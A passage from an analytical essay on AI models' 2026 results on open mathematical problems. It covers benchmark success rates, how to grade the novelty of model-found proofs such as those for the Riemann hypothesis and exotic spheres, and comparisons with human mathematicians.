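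Astra made 172 attempts at the other 63 problems and solved none, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 2%. All the attempts together added three solutions and cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. At this level, Astra solved a few problems reliably and most not at all, and repeating the attempt a few times rarely helped.

Requiring a Lean proof probably hides some mathematical ability. A model that found the unit distance disproof would also have had to formalize a deep theorem, and $300 would hardly have covered a proof that eventually took 1.2 million lines. The scores also went out of date quickly. By October 29, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, adds that a model can't have memorized the solution to an open problem, but that the solution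 it finds may not contain a significant new idea.

### Four thousand problems in October

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers by another internal model and disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. OpenAI arranged the papers into 372 groups. Counting each group as one solved problem gives a success rate of about 9%.

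The success rate depends on what counts as a success, and falls to about 6% if only full solutions count. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. Of the results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematical research.

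*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. If failed attempts took as long, the total including them was about 32 hours per result. However, the most celebrated result, which ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might lie, didn't come from the standard procedure, so the average doesn't describe it.

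A success rate of 6% or 9% on thousands of research problems is hard to dismiss as a few lucky hits. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't just searching for objects that are easy to check. But OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself and published that total together with the successes. Its announcement doesn't report how an earlier model did on the same problems.

Outsiders can't make that comparison without the full list of problems, and they can't rerun the model because OpenAI hasn't released it. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI helped set up had asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI replied that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models, and said it was working toward releasing this one.

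### Two hundred conjectures drawn at random

All these tests used hand-picked problems. To test ordinary conjectures, Jenne and colleagues drew theirs at random. They collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted online since February 2026 and used language models to discard those that were already settled or only background, which left 1,924. They then sampled 200 of the papers these came from and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures wouldn't count for more.

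The models made up to three attempts at each conjecture. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol received the whole paper and could search the web. If it didn't reach an answer, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried with Sol's notes but without web access. GPT-6 Astra Pro then tried the remaining conjectures with the notes from both earlier attempts. The prompts gave no mathematical advice about particular problems and allowed a model to answer "unresolved".

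| Pass | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed | Median cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

In total, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, covering 62.5% of the conjectures. A conjecture that went through all three passes typically cost about $3. Jenne and colleagues warn that the 62.5% isn't a rate of newly solved problems. They had each answer checked by a fresh copy of the model that wrote it, not by experts, and 84% passed. A copy may miss the same errors as the original, so fewer answers may be correct.

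Many of the answers were also less significant than they seemed. Some counterexamples worked only because the conjecture was carelessly worded. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another offered a graph with a single point. The mathematicians who wrote the conjectures had almost certainly meant to exclude such cases. The model reviewers attributed a large share of the counterexamples from the first two passes to such imprecise wording.

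The reviewers also graded novelty. In the first two passes, they rated about 60% of the counterexamples that had passed review as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. In the third pass, they rated five of the six counterexamples as nontrivial modifications of known objects. Both the counterexamples and the ratings came from models, but the ratings agree with what the researchers noticed when they read the answers.

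The proofs had a similar problem. Nine of the conjectures had already been settled in later papers that the filter had missed, although the model also gave its own argument for three of them. Other proofs followed quickly from known theorems. Some looked original to Jenne and colleagues, who aren't specialists in most of the fields involved.

A model could settle so many open conjectures for a dollar or two partly because "open" often means that nobody has tried very hard to solve them. Authors may add a conjecture to the end of a paper as a suggestion for later work, and many such conjectures never get serious attention. This explains much of the gap between the 62.5% here and the 3% that GPT-6 Astra scored on Bloom's selection, so a success rate on open problems depends as much on the problems as on the model.

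The order of the passes makes it hard to say what the stronger model contributed. GPT-6 Astra Pro resolved 17 of the 92 conjectures left open after the other two passes, but it had the notes from those passes, and seven of its 11 proofs built on them. A third attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with the same notes would have shown how many of the 17 needed a stronger model.

The notes are a poor guide to progress. Failed attempts in the third pass contained a median of eight statements with proofs and read as though a solution were close. But attempts with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next pass, and later passes sometimes found that an earlier claim was false.

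### The missing comparison

These tests compare finished products, which can differ in pretraining, post-training and the amount of thinking they do by default. When GPT-6 Astra reliably solves an Erdős problem that GPT-5.5 fails to solve, any of these differences could be the reason. None of the tests compares the base, post-trained and search-assisted versions of a single frontier model.

To separate the effects of post-training and search, a developer would need to test the base model and the post-trained model on the same open problems, each with and without a large search. All four versions would need the same total compute, which the versions without search could use for longer or repeated attempts. The base model would also need worked examples or other help with the format, because it might otherwise fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

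OEIS Open would be better than Bloom's 68 problems for comparing versions of a model from different stages of training. Finished models solve about 30% of OEIS Open, so another version could do much worse or somewhat better, and a run at $50 per conjecture costs at most about $25,000. Bloom's problems would be a poor choice because the best finished model solved only two of them in the benchmark run, so a base model's score of zero would mean very little. Access to base models is a harder problem. Leading developers generally keep theirs private, so only they could run the test on a frontier model. Other researchers could use open models such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish the weights from each stage of training, if those models can solve enough of the conjectures to show a difference.

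## What counts as a new idea in mathematics

A success rate shows how many problems a model solves but not what kind of thinking went into the solutions. One proof may be a long textbook calculation, while another introduces a method that mathematicians use for decades. A model that only carries out known methods more reliably has gained much less than one that can invent new ones.

New ideas in mathematics fall roughly into four grades:

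- a new result by known methods
- a known method carried into a new area
- a new technique
- a new theory with its own definitions

The grade depends on the idea, not on how famous the problem is, because a routine method can settle a famous conjecture and a new technique can first appear in the proof of a minor result.

### Human examples

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by taking any finite list of them, multiplying them together and adding 1. No prime on the list divides the result, so its prime factors are all missing from the list. A student who knows this argument can use the same method to prove a different theorem, that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do. The student takes any finite list of such primes, multiplies them together, then multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1. The result also leaves a remainder of 3. Multiplying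 numbers that leave a remainder of 1 only gives more such numbers, so at least one prime factor of the result must leave a remainder of 3, and it can't be on the list.

Greek geometers looked for a way to construct a cube with exactly twice the volume of a given one, using only a straightedge and compass. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel used algebra to prove that this is impossible. Each step with these tools gives lengths that solve linear or quadratic equations, and no chain of such equations leads to the cube root of 2. Mathematicians already had most of the algebra, and Wantzel's contribution was to apply it to a question about geometric construction.

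Georg Cantor introduced a new technique in 1891, when he proved that no list, even an infinite one, can contain every endless sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such list, he constructed a sequence whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first sequence, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second sequence, and so on. It therefore differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place. The argument takes only a few lines, and Alan Turing later used the technique to prove that no computer program can solve certain problems.

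Around 1830, Évariste Galois wanted to know which equations have a formula for their solutions, as quadratics do. He assigned each equation a group, the set of ways to rearrange its solutions without breaking any algebraic relation among them. In $x^2=2$, for example, $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$ can trade places. A formula exists exactly when the group breaks down into simple pieces of a certain kind. This was a new theory, and mathematicians now study groups for their own sake.

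The boundaries between the grades are blurry. Wantzel's proof might look like a new technique to a geometer and an exercise to an algebraist, so the grade depends partly on who is judging.

### Quantum parallel repetition

One of the results OpenAI released in August concerns games for two cooperating players, Alice and Bob, who can't communicate. In one such game, each privately receives a random bit, 0 or 1. To win, both must name the same player and correctly state that player's bit. Whichever player they name, the other has to guess the bit, so they win at most half the time.

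If Alice and Bob play two copies of the game at once, they can win both half the time, although one might expect only a quarter. In the first copy they both name Alice, and in the second they both name Bob. Each assumes that Alice's bit in the first copy equals Bob's bit in the second, and they win both copies whenever that is true.

The chances of winning therefore don't simply multiply. Ran Raz proved that the chance of winning every copy still falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. In the quantum version, the players share entangled particles, which can let them coordinate their answers better than any prearranged plan. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved that the chance falls at least polynomially in this version. With $n = 200$ copies, a chance that falls like $1/n$ would be 0.5%, while one that falls like $0.9^n$ would be less than one in a billion. OpenAI's model proved that the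 chance falls exponentially in the quantum version too.

Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof starts where his own paper stopped. It gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in the neighboring fields of operator theory and functional analysis. That description fits a known method applied in a new area. But one step looked to him like a leap of intuition, and he didn't know whether some broader theory would have made it obvious or what else it could prove. Yuen wrote within days of receiving the proof and said he didn't yet understand it. He hoped to hear from experts who found the calculations familiar.

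### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can reach an infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. A much simpler equation shows what makes this hard. Let $v$ be a speed that starts at 1 and changes according to

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^2-cv$$

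The term $v^2$ represents motion that amplifies itself, and $cv$ represents friction. Without friction, the speed is $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at time 1. If $c$ is 2, the speed falls toward zero instead. In a real fluid, the balance between the two effects varies with location and scale.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). Its proof uses an outside force to make a fluid blow up. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a similar result, found with Levent Alpöge, for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. In November, the pair posted a proof for Navier–Stokes without any outside force, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human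 mathematician?*, 2026).

The Euler result follows a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The mathematician Nestor Guillen writes in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), that Buckmaster gave their ideas considerable credit. So people had worked out much of the strategy before any model contributed, and the Euler result is probably best described as an extension of a known method. Buckmaster's credit doesn't show how much OpenAI's own proof draws on the same program.

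### Two results from October

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for the primes lie in a vertical strip, with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the center line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver along each edge of the strip. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

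As a result, the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. There are about $2\times10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. The new bound on the error is about $10^{21}$, and the Riemann hypothesis would lower it to about $10^{12}$.

Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH [the Riemann hypothesis]". The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that one of the October proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. Both remarks are about the strength of a result, which is little evidence of how original its ideas are. On originality, Leech and colleagues tentatively quote a comment that there was "nothing much". The paper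 proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers survive when certain multiples are removed, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the same release cite the paper, so the sieve may still prove useful.

Another October result concerns the tenth problem on David Hilbert's list from around 1900, which asks for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the problem as a surviving fragment of Hilbert's dream that every mathematical statement could be proved or disproved. In 1970, mathematicians completed a proof that no such procedure exists, but whether one exists for solutions in fractions stayed open. An equation such as $2x=1$ has a solution in fractions but not in whole numbers.

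The obvious plan was to find equations that pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. A procedure that answered the question for fractions could then have answered it for whole numbers too, and no procedure can do that. Nobody found suitable equations. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's 62-page proof does not use such equations. It relies on two other new theorems from the release, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity, the theory behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

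Humans had already developed both of those theories, so the main novelty seems to be the method for working around the missing equations. That method will count as a new technique if it also works for other number systems, and as an ingenious use of known theories if it works only here.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says there are "clever new ideas" throughout the October papers and has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with them. But he says this will happen if and when people understand the papers, so his claim is more a prediction than an assessment of the ideas.

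### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov about an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

The easier version comes down to counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution. It also makes each zero count several times over, as $(x-5)^3$ has a zero at 5 that counts three times. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree $D$, even when repeated zeros count separately. If there are $N$ solutions and each counts $m$ times, then

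$$Nm\le D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le \frac{D}{m}$$

A polynomial of degree 1,000 whose zeros each count ten times allows at most 100 solutions. Derivatives reveal repeated zeros, because a zero that counts ten times is also a zero of the first nine derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method is hard to carry over to them.

Alpöge writes in his account of the discovery that he was already combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and found the matching setting for the real problem. This led to theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt X$ lifts, or about 1,000 when $X$ is a million. Alpöge thinks this suggestion alone will astonish mathematicians and says there were tens of others like it.

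Extending Stepanov's method to the whole numbers would apply a known method to a new area, though it would be a spectacular example. The long chain of lifts looks more like a new technique, which would make it the best candidate so far for a new technique produced by a model. It also seems to use little from Claude's August result about two-thirds of the zeros, since Anthropic had written that it didn't expect the techniques behind that result to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

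The evidence for this reading is thin and comes mainly from one person, who works for the company that makes Claude. Alpöge admits that he lacks expertise in parts of the argument and that his timeline paraphrases Claude's summary of those parts, which "might make zero sense". This makes the ideas hard to grade. It doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean community has verified the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

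In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, called the news of the Riemann hypothesis proof "Amazing!" and looked forward to learning more as mathematicians come to understand it. He couldn't tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computation. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear Jack Thorne explain the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

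Understanding the proof will take time. It has 17 million lines of Lean, which no human has read in full, and would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language. Pagel thinks it almost certainly contains new connections between fields, and perhaps new techniques, but nobody knows where. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to shorten it enormously, and a short proof would show which ideas were essential.

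### Exotic spheres in four dimensions

Topologists regard two spaces as equivalent if a continuous map matches their points one to one and the reverse map is also continuous. A stricter standard requires the map to be smooth in both directions, with no creases or corners. An exotic sphere is equivalent to the ordinary sphere by the looser standard but not by the stricter one. John Milnor found examples in seven dimensions in 1956. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that no exotic spheres exist in four dimensions, and OpenAI disproved it in six papers dated December 4.

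To prove that two spaces aren't smoothly equivalent, mathematicians look for an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for equivalent spaces. One of the December proofs uses an invariant called a lasagna module, which Morrison had earlier defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). The definition starts with a surface inside the four-dimensional space. The surface runs into several small balls and meets their boundaries in knotted loops. Each ball gets an algebraic label that depends on its loops, and rules determine when two labeled pictures count as the same.

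*OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) explains that the model's proof applies this to surfaces made of pairs of parallel doughnut shapes with opposite orientations. The proof shows that the corresponding elements of the lasagna module are independent, which distinguishes the new spaces from the ordinary sphere.

Morrison is excited because the proof follows a program that Morrison helped develop. Human mathematicians had built the invariant and seen how it might be used, and the model found spaces on which it works. The proof is therefore mostly a new result by known methods, although the problem was one of the most famous in topology and nobody had found the right spaces before.

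The other proof works by counting monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. OpenAI formalized this proof in Lean. The Lean version establishes that one exotic sphere exists, while the papers show that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). Mathematicians have counted monopoles for decades, so this proof also starts from an established theory. Specialists may still find something new in how the model counted them.

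### Have the ideas changed since July?

In July 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the best AI contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques. Most later results also fit that description, as far as experts have been able to judge. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest reason to think the description no longer holds for the best contributions. The new sieve and the route around Hilbert's tenth problem are weaker reasons.

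None of these results is known to have introduced a new theory. After the August release, OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote that "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). He wrote this before the more impressive results of the autumn, but nothing in the published accounts of those results contradicts it.

A few months without a new theory is weak evidence that models can't produce one. Galois died in 1832, but his main work wasn't printed until 1846, so a survey of new ideas in the year after his death would have missed it. Developers also mostly ask their models to settle conjectures already stated in existing terms, which gives the models little occasion to propose a new subject. If a model did define a useful new concept while proving something, the definition could be unnoticed in those millions of lines of Lean.

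### Measuring novelty

Expert judgment is slow, and experts disagree, so some researchers have tried to compute novelty. *Proof Perplexity* (Das and Banerjee, 2026) measures how surprising a Lean proof is compared with Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Das and Banerjee tested the method on Claude's 2,399-step August proof about two-thirds of the zeros.

Each step gets two scores between 0 and 1. One shows how easily an automatic prover can rebuild the step from Mathlib and the earlier steps. If $w$ is the size of the original step and $w_B$ the size of the rebuilt version, the score is

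$$1-\frac{w_B}{w}$$

The other shows how much the step resembles existing parts of the library. The method takes the lower of the two scores, $\alpha$, with a minimum of about 0.002. The step's surprise is $-\log\alpha$, so a step is surprising if either score is low. Proof perplexity combines the steps, giving bigger ones more weight:

$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(-\log\alpha_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

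The proof scored 388 out of a possible 501. Das and Banerjee classify 2,032 of the steps as highly surprising. Three examples show what the number does and doesn't capture:

| Step | Rebuilding score | Resemblance score | Surprise (maximum 6.22) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of an integral | 1.0000 | 0.0023 | 6.08 | 64,703,611 |
| Rank-trace inequality | 0.9133 | 0.0480 | 3.04 | 150 |
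| Von Neumann's trace inequality | 0.0020 | 0.4457 | 6.22 | 85 |

Anthropic's technical report singled out the rank-trace inequality as the new ingredient in the proof, and Das and Banerjee see its low resemblance score as confirmation. But 1,992 of the 2,399 steps have the maximum surprise, which is about twice the inequality's. The derivative also has more than 400,000 times the inequality's weight, so changing the inequality's score would make no visible difference to the total.

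Von Neumann published his inequality in 1937, yet it gets the maximum score because it wasn't in Mathlib. Das and Banerjee acknowledge this and say that their measure certifies only what the prover can't recover from the library, not how many new ideas a proof contains. The experiment also scores just one proof, and without scores for ordinary human proofs, there is no way to tell whether 388 is high.

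A related measure, N. Somani's PriorProof, compares a proof with the library as it stood before the proof was added, to estimate how unusual its combination of earlier results would have looked at the time. This makes sense because a technique that was new in one year may be common a few years later. But the order in which people formalize theorems isn't the order in which they discovered them, so an old argument can look new if it enters the library late.

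Both measures could also miss a simple new idea. Cantor's argument involves little more than changing each digit. It would seem almost entirely ordinary under a measure based on which earlier results a proof cites, although it was one of the most influential techniques of its century.

Gaps in the libraries may become less of a problem. In November, the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalized several large bodies of work, including the classification of finite simple groups, which spans tens of thousands of pages (Quanta Magazine, *Transformation*, 2026). Novelty checks that used these libraries would make fewer mistakes like the one about von Neumann's inequality, but they would still need the date each idea first appeared.

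Porto built a system that checks whole papers. It translates their theorems into Lean and then applies three tests:

1. It searches Mathlib for the theorem, followed by two collections with more than 17 million statements from papers and textbooks.
2. It runs Lean's automatic tactics for up to a minute or so and calls the theorem trivial if one of them proves it.
3. It compares the sets of earlier results that two proofs use.

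If two proofs use the sets $A$ and $B$, the distance between them is

$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two proofs that each use ten results and share eight of them have a distance of 1 − 8/12, or about 0.33.

Porto tried the system on papers that their authors had withdrawn because someone else had already published the result. The trials ran into three obstacles. Lean can accept a translation whose meaning differs from that of the original theorem. The earlier publications often predate online preprints and are missing from the searchable collections. And the preprint server deletes a paper's source files when its authors withdraw it, which makes the test hard to repeat. The trials used only the statements of theorems, so Porto never ran the comparison of proofs, the only test of methods, on real papers.

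The test for triviality can also misclassify important results. One of Lean's tactics contains a shortcut that immediately proves that the square root of 2 is irrational. Without a special exception, the system would have labeled one of the great discoveries of Greek mathematics trivial. Searching for earlier statements doesn't help much with a famous conjecture, because the statement is already well known and the open question is whether the proof contains anything new.

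### The argument from recombination

Some people think that no such measurement is needed, because a language model can't have a new idea in the first place. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model's knowledge of mathematics comes from what people have written.
2. Its proofs can therefore only combine ideas that people already had.
3. Combining existing ideas doesn't produce a new one.

The first premise is mostly true of pretraining but less true of RLVR, where the verifier also supplies information. AlphaZero learned Go without any human games.

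The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Whether a proof only combines existing ideas depends on how large the pieces are. Every proof in Lean is a combination of axioms and rules of logic, so by that standard no proof contains a new idea. If the pieces are whole techniques, the claim is more interesting, but someone has to check it against actual proofs. For example, a chain of $\sqrt X$ theta lifts uses a known operation, so someone would have to check whether anyone had used it that way before.

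The third premise would also rule out much celebrated human work. Wantzel combined other people's algebra with a two-thousand-year-old problem. Choosing the right combination can be most of the work. There are about 8 trillion ways to pick five techniques from 1,000 known ones, before deciding how to use them. Das and Banerjee similarly reply that a combination can be nontrivial if mathematicians had missed it and it opens up new research.

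This reply shows that recombination can produce new ideas, but not that models can produce every kind of new idea. Somebody had to invent groups before anyone could combine them with something else, and so far people have supplied the major theories that models use. A weaker version of the argument therefore still holds, which is that nobody has yet shown that models can create such theories.

Guillen instead interprets the same facts using a proposal by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others, who see large models as a social technology that gives people access to what other people have learned. On this view, a model's output can contain a new and insightful idea, and mathematicians should take communal pride in it because it grew out of their work. Guillen wrote most of his essay before the Navier–Stokes announcements, and he saw Buckmaster's credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as support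 for this view. But his account is about who deserves credit, which doesn't determine whether an idea is original, since a mathematician who learned everything from books and colleagues can still have an original idea.

A better test of a technique is whether others can reuse it. Turing, for example, applied Cantor's argument to computer programs. Guillen cites the mathematician William Thurston's point that mathematicians absorb theorems and find new uses for them, as well as proving them. This takes longer than checking a proof in Lean, so there has been little time to see whether others can reuse the techniques behind the most ambitious results of 2026.

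### Uncredited sources

Calling an idea new means claiming that nobody thought of it before. One earlier source can refute that claim, but failing to find one is weak evidence for it, especially if such a source might be old or use different terms. The problem is worse with a model, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text and may reproduce an idea without any record of where it came from.

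In the second batch of First Proof, some correct proofs came close to plagiarism. In several cases the systems had translated an existing proof line by line, keeping even its notation, without citing it. A reader who didn't know the original could have taken such an answer for a new result by known methods, or even for a new technique. Porto adds that the systems did better on problems that resembled published results.

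The origin of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is in dispute. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumors about it were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI has denied all the allegations. Guillen describes Buckmaster's statement as making serious allegations of misconduct, but according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), Buckmaster said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his and Alpöge's data and that he wasn't accusing anyone. The proof's origin doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but if the model had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, some of the ideas in the proof would be theirs, and the result would be weaker evidence of what the model can invent.

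A proof's sources are harder to trace when it is badly written. Yuen complains that the paper on parallel repetition explains routine material at length but introduces its central idea deep in the text, as if it were obvious. In August, Alpöge used Claude to write a paper of nearly 100 pages on a famous question about the six-dimensional sphere. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check".

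Records of how a model found a proof could help, but developers publish few of them. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of OpenAI's October results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Yuen had such a document for the August proof, but the key idea appeared immediately after the problem statement, so he still couldn't tell where the idea had come from.

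## How the models compare with human mathematicians

By the summer of 2026, most of the best-known AI results in mathematics settled a question by producing an object, such as a map or an arrangement of points. Few proved that something is always true. Timothy Gowers, who had praised the unit distance proof, tried to explain this pattern a few days after OpenAI's August release. If models and people are good at different kinds of problems, the difference might show which abilities the models have gained from training and search and which they still lack.

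### Examples and counterexamples

Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, points to the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures and to two results from August. In one, OpenAI's model constructed the first non-sofic group. (A group is sofic if, roughly, rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes.) The other is about how many points a set can have if every two points are joined by a line in one of $k$ colors and no triangle has three sides of the same color.

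An easy method handles $2^k$ points with $k$ colors. It splits the points into halves, uses one color for every line between the halves, and repeats inside each half with the next color. But two colors are enough for five points in a ring, with red for lines between neighbors and blue for the rest. Arranging five such rings in a larger ring takes two more colors for the lines between rings, so four colors handle 25 points instead of 16. OpenAI's model proved that the largest number of points $k$ colors can handle grows faster than $c^k$ for any fixed $c$.

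It is hard to say which results count as counterexamples. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number $N$ such that every odd number above $N$ is the sum of three primes. This is literally a statement that a certain number exists, but nobody would call $N$ an example. In 1981, Efim Gluskin proved that there is a positive constant $c$ such that every dimension $n$ has two normed spaces (spaces with a notion of length) at least $cn$ apart. His statement has almost the same logical form as Vinogradov's, yet his result is plainly an example. Gowers thinks the two results differ in where the difficulty lies. The whole challenge of Vinogradov's theorem is making three primes add up to a given number. Gluskin could easily give his spaces the right dimension, and the hard part was finding two that were so far apart.

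Expectations matter too, because people usually call something a counterexample only if they had good reason to believe the statement it refutes. Gowers doubts that many experts firmly believed all groups were sofic. He had once worked on the coloring problem, looking for the kind of construction the model eventually found.

Gowers doubts that models have a special talent for existence statements, because ordinary proofs also involve looking for things that exist, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work. He suggests that models do best when a problem can be solved by trying many fairly ordinary ideas, because they know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after many failures. His main evidence is that experts are often amazed by a result at first, then decide that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. This evidence is weak, because most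 proofs look easier once someone has found them.

### Eight ways to find an example

Gowers lists eight methods that mathematicians use and guesses which ones suit current models:

| Method | How it works | Suits models? |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Try standard examples one by one | Yes |
| Standard constructions | Combine known objects, as with the rings of five | No guess |
| Step by step | Satisfy infinitely many easy conditions in turn | Yes |
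| Random choice | Show that a random object has a chance of working | Yes, unless the proof needs new ideas |
| Generic choice | Show that the objects that fail are negligibly rare | Yes |
| Leaving it open | Start the proof and let it determine what the object must be like | Needs judgment |
| Proving the opposite | Try to prove that no such object exists, and learn from where this fails | Needs judgment |
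| Successive approximation | Find out what is wrong with a guess and correct it | Needs judgment |

The claim that $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every whole number $n \ge 0$ is false, but someone who tries the numbers in order will get 40 primes before $n=40$ gives $1681=41^2$. They could find a counterexample more directly by asking what value of $n$ would make the sum divisible by 41. Choosing $n=41$ works because all three terms are then multiples of 41.

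The last three methods in the table need what Gowers calls a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ paths to search. Someone who can rule out all but two options at each step has only about a million. Gowers thought that models didn't yet have this sense. GPT-5.6 Pro often told him that it had reduced his problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first but no longer did after five such reductions without progress. Similarly, in the random sample of conjectures described earlier, attempts that proved more intermediate statements were no more likely to lead to a solution.

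He gives two reasons why models might not easily develop a nose for promising directions. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so pretraining data contains few examples of good and bad directions. And a system that can search quickly gains less from searching selectively. Reinforcement learning weakens both reasons. During training, a model produces many dead ends of its own, and if its attempts have a length limit, it fails when it spends too long on them. AlphaProof's network also learned to estimate how much of a proof remained, which is a simple form of this ability.

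Mathematicians' judgment can also steer them away from an approach that works. Nature reports that an AI solution to Erdős problem 1196 used a strategy that surprised specialists. The Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

### Testing the pattern against October

Of the 372 results that OpenAI released eight weeks later, only 78, or 21%, were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. That doesn't contradict Gowers, who had said that models could prove difficult theorems too.

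The 21% also can't show whether models are better at finding counterexamples than at proving theorems, because that depends on how many of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried were false conjectures. If 10% were false and the rest true, the model refuted about 20% of the false ones and proved 8% of the true ones. If 40% were false, it refuted 5% of the false ones and proved 12% of the true ones. Nobody knows the real proportion, because most of the problems are still open.

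Gowers wrote that the strongest theorems proved by models had mostly not matched their strongest counterexamples. This soon went out of date, because the October result about the zeta function and the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis are both theorems about every zero of a function. Some other famous results that autumn do fit his pattern, including the fluid that blows up and the exotic spheres.

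His explanation is harder to test. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, which rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents. But even a million tokens is around 1,500 pages, enough to try many ideas.

Gowers said a proof would convince him that models had overcome this limitation if it surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That problem asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. The solution used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and a flurry of new work followed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might qualify, but mathematicians need to understand it better before they can tell.

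### Proving Euclid again

We can also compare models and people on theorems that both can prove. In November 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues had models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* (*AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could use, but not Euclid's proof. It had to record everything it used.

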